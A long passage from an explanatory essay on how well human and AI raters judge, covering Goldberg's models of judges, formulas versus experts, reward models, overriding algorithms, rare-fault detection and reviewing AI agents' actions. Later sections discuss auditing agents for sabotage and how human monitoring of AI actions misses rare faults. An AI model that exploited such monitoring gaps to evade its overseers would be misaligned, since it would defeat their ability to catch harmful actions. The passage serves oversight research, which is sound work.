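Practice can improve how people weight features. G averaged .85 in tasks where judges could learn over repeated trials, compared with .70 in other tasks, and Karelaia and Hogarth still found an advantage after allowing for how predictable the tasks were. The product of G and R_s rose by an average of .20 over about a hundred trials.

Judges improved more, after allowing for their initial performance, when they received *task information*, which tells them how the cues relate to the criterion. They might learn, for example, that a confident tone is almost useless for predicting accuracy but that sources supporting the claims are very useful. Karelaia and Hogarth found no reliable benefit from *outcome feedback*, which tells judges the correct result after each verdict. Earlier studies had found that it helped in simple tasks with two cues but not in complex,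 uncertain ones, where it could even impede learning.

Learning the right weights from outcomes is hard because even a judge with perfect weights will often be wrong. If R_e is .80, the cues leave 36% of the variation in the criterion unexplained. A rater who correctly trusts a well-sourced answer, then learns that it was false, may start to distrust sources in general. To learn the right lesson, the rater would need to combine many outcomes and many cues at once, which people do badly.

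The evidence conflicts on whether showing judges their own weights helps them. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in the Brunswik Society's newsletter, call it much more effective than outcome feedback for learning complex tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that either kind of feedback helped, but their analysis compared studies with different tasks and starting levels, so it could have missed a real effect. Showing judges their weights may also not be enough on its own, because learning that you give length a weight of .4 doesn't tell you whether it should be .4 or zero.

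Feedback of this kind made Grok 4.1 Fast worse at the court cases, and the model overcorrected in the credit study. After Weller and Barkett pointed out that it approved too few applicants, its approval rate rose from 37.5% to 99.5%.

The safest way to train human raters is to combine practice with task information drawn from answers that experts have already checked. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that people learn more when they have to work out the cues for themselves and when the cues overlap, and both conditions usually hold for raters of AI answers. The training needs updating when the models change, because a feature that correlates with accuracy in one model's answers may not in the next model's.

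## Consistency, and why formulas often beat judges

A rater may know that a wrong dose matters more than a dead link and still mark wrong doses down harder on some days than on others. Good weights help only if the rater applies them consistently. As a remedy, psychologists have tested replacing the judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own past verdicts. On most tasks, the formula has been more accurate than the judge.

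### Three kinds of inconsistency

Raters can contradict their own earlier verdicts. An overseer can measure this by showing them some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. In the 2025 paper *Consistency Is Key*, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues did this across four language tasks and found that human labelers changed their answers about 25% of the time. The tasks weren't ratings of chatbot answers, but researchers who collect labels rarely report this kind of check.

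Raters can also contradict each other. In the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their labelers agreed 72% of the time on which of two summaries was better, close to the rate for InstructGPT. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. If every labeler independently picked the group's favorite with the same probability p, two of them would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 72% when p is about 0.83. On that simple assumption, about one verdict in six goes against the group's usual choice.

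Finally, raters' verdicts can depart from their own rule, and R_s measures how closely they follow it. Having a rater score the same items twice helps to explain a low R_s, because no formula can predict random changes of mind. R_s² therefore can't exceed the correlation between the two sets of scores, apart from overfitting. Suppose that correlation is .81 and R_s is .70. The formula then explains 49% of the variation in the scores, random fluctuation accounts for 19%, and the remaining 32% is stable behavior that the formula misses.

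### How AI raters vary

A language model doesn't get tired, and it will usually repeat its verdict on an identical prompt if its randomness is turned down. But its verdict can change when a detail unrelated to quality changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested this by swapping the order of two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both ways for only 65% of pairs. It picked whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. The test was hard because the same model had written both answers, and they were often about equally good.

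In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Lin Shi and colleagues ran more than 150,000 comparisons with 15 AI judges. They found that the effect of the order of the answers was not just due to chance. It varied between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on how far apart the answers were in quality.

The format of the question matters too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues added irrelevant but appealing features to answers, such as a more assertive tone. This reversed about 35% of an AI judge's choices between two answers but only 9% of its verdicts when it scored each answer separately.

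Some AI raters are inconsistent even on identical inputs. In *Rating Roulette*, another 2025 paper, Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier had language models score the same texts repeatedly and described the scores as almost arbitrary in the worst case. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct a steady preference for the first answer. Suppose a judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first, and answer B deserves a score 0.3 points higher than answer A. A will win by 0.2 when it comes first, however often the overseer repeats the comparison, and B will win by 0.8 when the order is reversed. Averaging the two orders gives B its correct lead of 0.3.

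### Goldberg's clinicians and their models

In 1970, Goldberg published the best-known test of replacing judges with copies of themselves. He used test profiles that Meehl had collected from 861 patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 29 clinical psychologists rated each profile from least to most psychotic without seeing the diagnosis.

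Psychologists at the time believed that experts read MMPI profiles by looking for patterns, so that a high score on one scale might mean different things depending on the others. If so, a weighted sum should have been a poor substitute for a clinician. Goldberg fitted one regression to each clinician's ratings, using only the 11 scores. The diagnoses played no part in setting the weights, so each formula, or *model of the judge*, could learn only from the clinician. (Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, but it has nothing to do with the statistical resampling technique of the same name.)

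Goldberg then compared everyone's accuracy:

| Method | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights for the 11 scores | .46 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
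| Least accurate model | .16 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

The models beat 25 of the 29 clinicians. The gains were small, .03 on average and .07 at most, but no clinician beat the model by a meaningful margin. A formula that just added and subtracted five scores did better than every clinician, although its developer had access to the diagnoses.

Goldberg also checked whether the models worked on new patients. When the weights were fitted to half of the profiles, the model still beat the judge in 86% of the comparisons on the other half. When they were fitted to only 86 profiles, it did so in 72%. At one clinic, however, the typical judge reached .20 and the typical model only .13.

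### When removing noise helps

A model of the judge is useful because it keeps the judge's weights but not the judge's boredom, fatigue or distractions. Its accuracy is G·R_e. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, this averaged .64 across their 259 environments, compared with .55 for the judges. Subtracting the lens model equation from G·R_e shows where the difference comes from:

Δ = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

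The part before the minus sign is the gain from perfect consistency. The part after it is the cost of throwing away anything valid in the judge's departures from the formula. The two are equal, and the model has no advantage, when

C = G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)).

For a judge with average values of G, R_e and R_s, this break-even point is a C of about .35. The average C was only .05, so most judges don't have nearly enough additional insight to make up for their inconsistency. Goldberg's clinicians came closer, with a break-even point of about .13 and a C of .08, which is why their models gained so little.

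Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised R_s from .77 to .89, because individual lapses mostly cancelled out. This left less noise for a model to remove and lowered the break-even point for C to about .09. Averaging also strengthened whatever valid nonlinear judgment the clinicians shared, which raised C to .13. The averaged ratings therefore did slightly better than a formula that copied them.

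A model of the judge also doesn't help when the judge weighs the evidence badly, as the pathologists who rated Hodgkin's slides did.

However, a linear model can work even when the judge's rule isn't a weighted sum. In a 1961 experiment that Goldberg describes, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson taught people to value shapes by a rule that no weighted sum could match exactly, because the effect of one feature depended on the others. After training, one person's values had a correlation of .84 with the correct ones, and a linear model of that person reached .89.

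Karelaia and Hogarth found that the formula's advantage over judges was larger when the criterion was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent and less expert, when they had no chance to learn, and when the experimenter supplied the cues. It was smaller when cues overlapped. People who rate AI outputs seldom find out whether they were right, which favors the formula, but they usually have to find the cues themselves and the cues overlap a good deal, which reduces its advantage. An overseer would therefore have to test both the formula and the raters on answers of known quality.

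### How large the gain is

Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies in which judges had received no feedback, covering 52 tasks and 1,110 judges. The tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to predicting share prices and marathon times. Models of the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves in 42 of the 52 tasks.

| Judges | Number of tasks | Mean gain in correlation | 95% confidence interval |
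|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | .07 | .01 to .13 |
| Novices | 20 | .12 | .03 to .20 |
| Experts | 32 | .03 | −.07 to .10 |

The gain for experts might therefore be zero. The novices' average depends partly on eight students who predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Models of these students beat them by .73 with one kind of information and .67 with another. Without those two results, the novices' average would be about .10. At the other extreme, people who estimated IQ from inkblot tests in one study beat their models by .14 to .19, but they judged only 30 cases with 10 cues, which is too few cases to fit a reliable regression.

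Researchers disagree about how much the gain really varies from task to task. Karelaia and Hogarth report wide variation. Kaufmann and Wittmann found none beyond chance in their main analysis. But when they added estimated results for 12 tasks to make up for suspected unpublished ones, the average gain rose to .10, and they attributed 84% of the variation to real differences between tasks.

The main analysis seems poorly suited to detecting variation. Its intervals are close to the result of treating each judge as a single observation of a correlation. With 1,110 observations, the standard error is about 1/√1110, or .03, which gives the published interval of .07 ± .06. Such intervals are probably too wide, because each judge made dozens or hundreds of judgments, and the model and the judge were tested on the same cases. For a task with eight judges, this approach would give a standard error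 of about .35, so even a gain of .73 would hardly look unusual. The lack of detectable variation is therefore weak evidence that a model of the judge helps equally everywhere, and the interval for experts is a poor guide to whether they benefit.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also tried to correct for measurement error and similar artifacts. On the 44 tasks with enough information, the correction raised the estimated gain from .07 to .23. Experts also appeared to gain more than novices (.22 against .17). But on these tasks experts gained more even before the correction (.13 against .02), so measurement error can't explain the reversal. A likelier cause is that this analysis averaged the parts of the lens model equation across tasks before multiplying them, which can distort the result. The .07 is the safer estimate because it comes from comparing judges and models task by task. Whether experts benefit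 less remains an open question.

### Random weights against experts

If consistency matters so much, even arbitrary weights should do well when applied to every case. Yu and Kuncel tested this with the 847 candidates for management jobs whom assessors had rated on seven dimensions. In one set of simulations, a computer drew seven random weights between 0 and .5 and used them to score every candidate in a sample. In the other, it drew new weights for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel repeated both procedures 10,000 times.

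| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, same for every candidate | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |

Random weights that stayed the same beat the assessors in 77% of the simulations at company A and in all of them at company B. All the weights were positive, so choosing them still required knowing the direction of each cue, as in Dawes's comparisons.

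At company B the assessors were barely more accurate than random weights that changed with every candidate. An assessor who always put too much weight on the wrong dimension could be just as inaccurate, so this result doesn't show that the assessors were changing their own weights at random. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per assessor to measure each one's consistency. Drawing new weights each time is also a cruder error than most people make, because unless someone rescales the weights, a candidate can score highly just when the weights drawn happen to be large.

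### Clinical against mechanical combination

A model of the judge is only one kind of formula. Most of the debate that Meehl started concerns formulas that weight factors by outcomes or earlier research, or simply count them. Grove and Meehl trace the comparison of formulas with judges back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favor. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they made no prediction for many of the men.

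In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale of 30 ratings predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have. The scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%, when the published results are weighted by the number of patients. Many of the ratings were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some highly interpretive.

The meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies of human behavior and health, with 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl explain that a difference counted as meaningful if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. So formulas often beat judges, but it is more accurate to say that they rarely lose to them. Ties also favor the formula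 in practice, because it is usually cheaper to run.

The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had. Kaufmann and Wittmann mention reviews of other fields that also favored formulas, one of political forecasting by Philip Tetlock and one of counseling by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. In the research on mental health practitioners, statistical methods had an advantage of about 13% in the most rigorous comparisons.

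For hiring and university admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), combined 25 samples from 17 studies:

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

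After the strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed. Some individual samples favored people. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula.

The case for formulas is weaker in diagnosing physical illness. Few studies have compared diagnostic rules directly with doctors' judgment, and the rules have rarely done better. Often the two set different thresholds for calling a patient sick, so one misses fewer sick patients and the other correctly clears more healthy ones. The better choice then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which a correlation doesn't measure.

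In most of this research, judges were not denied the information they normally use. That is a common objection, and it does apply to some experiments, such as Goldberg's, in which the clinicians never met a patient. But Grove and Meehl report that in most of their studies the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, and that the formula never had more than the clinicians. In one study from 1943, college counselors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal form. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record did as well as the counselors for women and better for men.

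The objection has some force against studies of models of judges, where experimenters often supplied a fixed list of cues. Karelaia and Hogarth also found a larger advantage for the model there. A rater who can open a link or run a program may learn something a formula fitted to a fixed list would miss, including the rare fact that should decide the case.

### What committees add

An overseer can also reduce noise by averaging several raters. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a part that all the raters share and a random error of the rater's own. If the scores have a variance of 1 and two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ, the shared part has a variance of ρ and the error has a variance of 1 − ρ. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone but divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the shared part,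 is therefore

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one rater has a reliability of .50, five raters have a combined reliability of (5 × .50) / (1 + 4 × .50) = .83. Accuracy rises with the square root of reliability, so it improves more slowly than reliability does. The table uses an assumed correlation of .40 between a single rater's scores and the true quality of the answers.

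| Number of raters | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .40 |
| 2 | .67 | .46 |
| 3 | .75 | .49 |
| 5 | .83 | .52 |
| 10 | .91 | .54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .57 |

Accuracy levels off at .57 because the part of their judgments that raters share includes mistakes as well as knowledge. If every rater thinks longer answers are more accurate, the average rating will favor longer answers, and adding raters will make that average more reliable without removing the bias. High reliability may then give the overseer false confidence.

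Goldberg's clinicians illustrate this limit. The rise from .28 for a typical clinician to .35 for all 29 implies that the correlation between any two clinicians' ratings averaged about .6. By the same formula, five clinicians would have reached about .33, as good as the model of the whole group, and a thousand would have reached only about .35. The best weighting of the same 11 scores reached .46. Most of that gap came from errors the clinicians shared, which adding more clinicians would not have removed.

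Stiennon and colleagues found a similar benefit with summaries. A single labeler agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and a majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If each labeler had departed from the researchers' choices independently of the others, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. Some summaries were presumably hard for everyone, and the researchers didn't always agree with each other.

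Committees of AI raters have the same weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Five AI raters may therefore provide much less than five independent opinions. Human raters should at least record their verdicts before discussing them, so that one confident person doesn't persuade the others to make the same mistake.

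### The reward model as a model of its raters

Having every rater judge every answer is expensive. Goldberg suggested modeling the group's average judgment instead, which would keep most of the benefit of a committee and free its members for other work. A reward model is similarly trained on the choices of many people, most of whom have seen only a small part of the data.

The reward models for InstructGPT predicted labelers' choices about as well as could be expected. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the models predicted the choices of the labelers who had trained them 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Goldberg had similarly noted that linear models usually predict a judge about as well as the judge's own consistency allows.

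Unlike Goldberg's regressions, a reward model doesn't start from a list of cues, so it can learn from features that an analyst would have left out and reproduce judgments that no weighted sum would capture. It can also memorize noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model did this after a single pass through the data when they treated every comparison as a separate example, so they grouped the comparisons by prompt.

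If the training works well, one rater's slip has little effect on the scores, but bias that the raters share remains. In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of them will have the same flaw.

Removing noise can even make a shared bias more harmful. Suppose that 65% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. A single rater chosen at random picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 76% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that has learned these preferences exactly scores the wrong answer ln(.65/.35), or about .62, points higher. Anyone who uses that model to choose between the two answers will get the wrong one every time.

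## Overruling a formula in exceptional cases

A formula makes the same mistake every time the same facts come up, so many people want someone to be able to overrule it. The standard argument for this comes from Meehl's 1954 book. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, habits and personality to predict that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Psychologists call this a *broken-leg case*, a case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for any reasonable amount of data to give them a reliable weight.

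In a 1957 paper, Meehl advised clinicians to overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg and "otherwise, very, very seldom". The father who had taken most of a packet of ibuprofen since breakfast was a broken-leg case for a rubric about doses.

### Noticing, knowing and leaving alone

To overrule a formula well, a person has to notice the unusual fact, know that it matters, and not make exceptions for facts that don't. The professor's broken leg is an easy case because anyone would notice the plaster cast, everyone knows that people with fresh fractures stay at home, and nobody would make the same exception for a professor who was merely tired. In less obvious cases, a person can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. A rater who checks medical replies may miss the packet of ibuprofen. Another may notice it without knowing how much ibuprofen is dangerous.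 A third may catch the overdose but also fail good replies to people who mention taking two tablets.

Dawes once tested whether unusual facts about applicants for graduate study were decisive. Dawes and colleagues describe how he found a cut-off on grades and test scores that would have removed 55% of the applicants the Oregon psychology department had rejected and none of those it had accepted. The next year he told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on any applicant below it who seemed to have a particular strength that the scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The committee's own ratings were the standard, so the test can't show how these applicants would have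 done as students. But it does show how easily a fact can seem to justify an exception and turn out not to matter.

### When overruling helps

Let p be the share of cases that the formula gets wrong, h the share of those that a person corrects, and f the share of the formula's right verdicts that the person spoils. Overruling improves accuracy only if

p·h > (1 − p)·f.

A rater's h depends on both noticing the decisive facts and understanding them. A rater who notices 80% of these facts and understands 75% of the ones they notice has an h of 60%. Raters keep f low by accepting the formula's answer in ordinary cases.

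Suppose the formula is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, h is 60% and f is 5%. The person corrects 6 of the 10 wrong verdicts and spoils about 50 of the 990 right ones. The same person would be useful alongside a worse formula:

| Formula's errors | Corrected, per 1,000 cases | Spoiled, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy of formula alone | Accuracy after overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 99.0% | 94.7% |
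| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 80.0% | 88.0% |

Rearranging the condition gives p > f / (h + f), so this person breaks even when the formula is wrong about 7.7% of the time. As formulas and AI raters improve, a reviewer who once helped can start doing harm, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't declined.

The person could be more reluctant to overrule, but that would lower h as well as f. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, can be used to estimate by how much. It assumes that the person finds each case more or less suspicious and overrules when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong verdicts, an h of 60% and an f of 5% mean that average suspicion is about 1.9 standard deviations higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. With 1%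 of verdicts wrong, the threshold that gives the fewest errors has an h of about 7% and an f of about 0.04%. In 10,000 cases, a reviewer using that threshold would correct about 7 of the 100 wrong verdicts and spoil about 4 right ones. Caution therefore prevents a net loss, but a large gain requires better evidence of which verdicts are wrong.

All this assumes that every error does equal harm. In the 1,000 cases above, the reviewer who corrects 6 verdicts and spoils 50 is still worth having if each correction prevents more than about eight times the harm each spoiled verdict causes. That could easily be true when a correction stops an AI agent from deleting a database and a spoiled verdict only delays a harmless command.

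### How overrides have worked out

In a 1989 article, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a study in which clinicians tried to identify progressive brain damage from test results. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases without the formula's result and 75% with it. Less experienced clinicians were right in 63% without it and 68% with it. Both groups would have done better by following the formula every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions, so more of their changes are wrong than right.

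Knowledge of the subject can make this worse. In another experiment that Dawes and colleagues mention, people had to identify past winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew less about baseball did better than the experts, apparently because they used this rule more often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 right answers they would have gotten by always following it.

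The largest field study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

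Evaluating those decisions is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The outcomes for those defendants give a good estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had released everyone below that score. Angelova and colleagues extended this estimate across the range of scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look inaccurate.

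On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, though they overruled it about as often as their colleagues did and for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

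Letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would be difficult, because even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Years of experience didn't distinguish the best judges from the rest, though the best were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges also had little chance to learn anything decisive, because they usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

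Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information to work with. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest, so the workers seem to have recognized families in real need.

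Workers were less discriminating when the tool wrongly flagged a referral. It flagged the highest-risk referrals for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers dropped 43% of the referrals flagged by mistake, but also 34% of all flagged referrals. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, because workers had to consider more than the score.

The fault resembled the broken-leg case because the tool had lost facts about a family's history that the workers could still look up. The workers had also heard the call, and they had learned to judge referrals before the tool existed. The tool showed them only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also shown a summary of the family's history, workers might have trusted the summary and not opened the records.

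AI advice usually comes with a persuasive explanation. In a 2025 experiment on automation bias, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had doctors diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, even though all of them had trained in using AI and could have ignored the advice.

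The best-known evidence in favor of human judgment comes from business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five forecasting tasks and found that combining a statistical model with managers' forecasts always beat either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two. They also examined a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally.

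A 50–50 average differs from an override because the manager can't discard the model's forecast and the rule treats every case alike. Managers also had inside information the model lacked, which Dawes and colleagues think may explain the result. They recommend adding such information to the model and checking whether it predicts anything. This is good advice for facts that recur, such as a planned promotion, but not for a fact nobody has seen before. *Man vs. Model* (1990) reports that economists who adjusted their models by hand also improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

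### Why people miss rare faults

Even people who know exactly what to look for miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when targets appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

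Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed about 12%.

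People also miss a particular kind of target more often when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI outputs might therefore see many minor faults and still miss a kind that almost never occurs.

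Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. This figure may be too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts. The shift is partly sensible, since a reviewer who needs more evidence to report a fault makes fewer mistakes overall when faults are rare. It becomes dangerous when a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm.

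Feedback after every item made people even more cautious, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time can shift the other way. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began calling purple dots blue. Someone who sorts AI outputs into safe and unsafe may similarly start marking harmless ones as unsafe when dangerous ones become scarce, which would raise f. Studies of realistic searches without feedback have mostly found no reliable shift in either direction, so an overseer would have to measure whether the reviewers shift, and which way.

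People also miss rare targets when their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Older research on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals, is consistent with this. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for an occasional double jump of its hand, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments disappear, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's log also remains available, so a reviewer who has lost concentration can at least go back.

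### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI agents now do this kind of reviewing all day. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show how careful users are, because most requests are presumably fine and people also refuse harmless ones when they want the work done differently. To tell whether the approval step adds any safety, one would need to know what share of the harmful requests users refused.

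Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, although an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions caught real faults.

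Someone who audits an agent for sabotage has a harder job than a programmer watching their own project. AISI notes that such auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing. Even an alert auditor may then be unable to tell an odd command from an ordinary one. The visual search experiments don't capture this difficulty, because their participants knew what a target looked like.

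### Planting known faults

Most attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results.

Planting known targets among the real items works better. Airport security already does this by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the real searches. Adding 50 searches with planted letters raised detection of the real letters from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people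 looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes before giving up.

This also limits the method. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted dose errors will probably get better at catching them, but may still miss an unnecessary drug. Planted faults therefore need to vary, but even then they can't include a fault nobody has imagined, which is the kind people are supposed to catch.

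The evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies, only one of which raised detection. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. False feedback, such as telling people they missed targets that weren't there, can also make them more willing to report a target, but it requires the overseer to deceive the reviewers.

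Planted items can also be used to measure h and f. Suppose an overseer adds 50 actions with known faults to 1,000 AI actions, 10 of which are really faulty. Faulty actions then make up 5.7% of what the reviewer sees, up from 1%. If the reviewer catches 30 of the planted ones, h for faults of that kind is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Measuring f takes many more items. If the formula is wrong 1% of the time and h is 60%, the reviewer can spoil only about 0.6% of the formula's right verdicts before overruling adds more errors than it removes. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.6%, the overseer would need to test the reviewer on about 500 verdicts already known to be right, and the reviewer would have to leave all of them alone.

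## Where people are right and AI raters are wrong

Planted faults show how well a reviewer catches the kinds of error an overseer has already thought of. Researchers find out which real errors people catch by having people and AI models judge the same items separately, then comparing their mistakes. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

Shi and colleagues call the share of items on which the human verdict is right and the AI verdict is wrong the *opportunity*. They call the reverse, the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong, the *risk*, because anyone who took the person's verdict there would lose a correct one. If someone could pick a correct verdict whenever either judge had given one, accuracy would reach a ceiling of

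ceiling = AI accuracy + opportunity.

The ceiling also equals human accuracy plus risk, so a combination can beat the better judge by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk.

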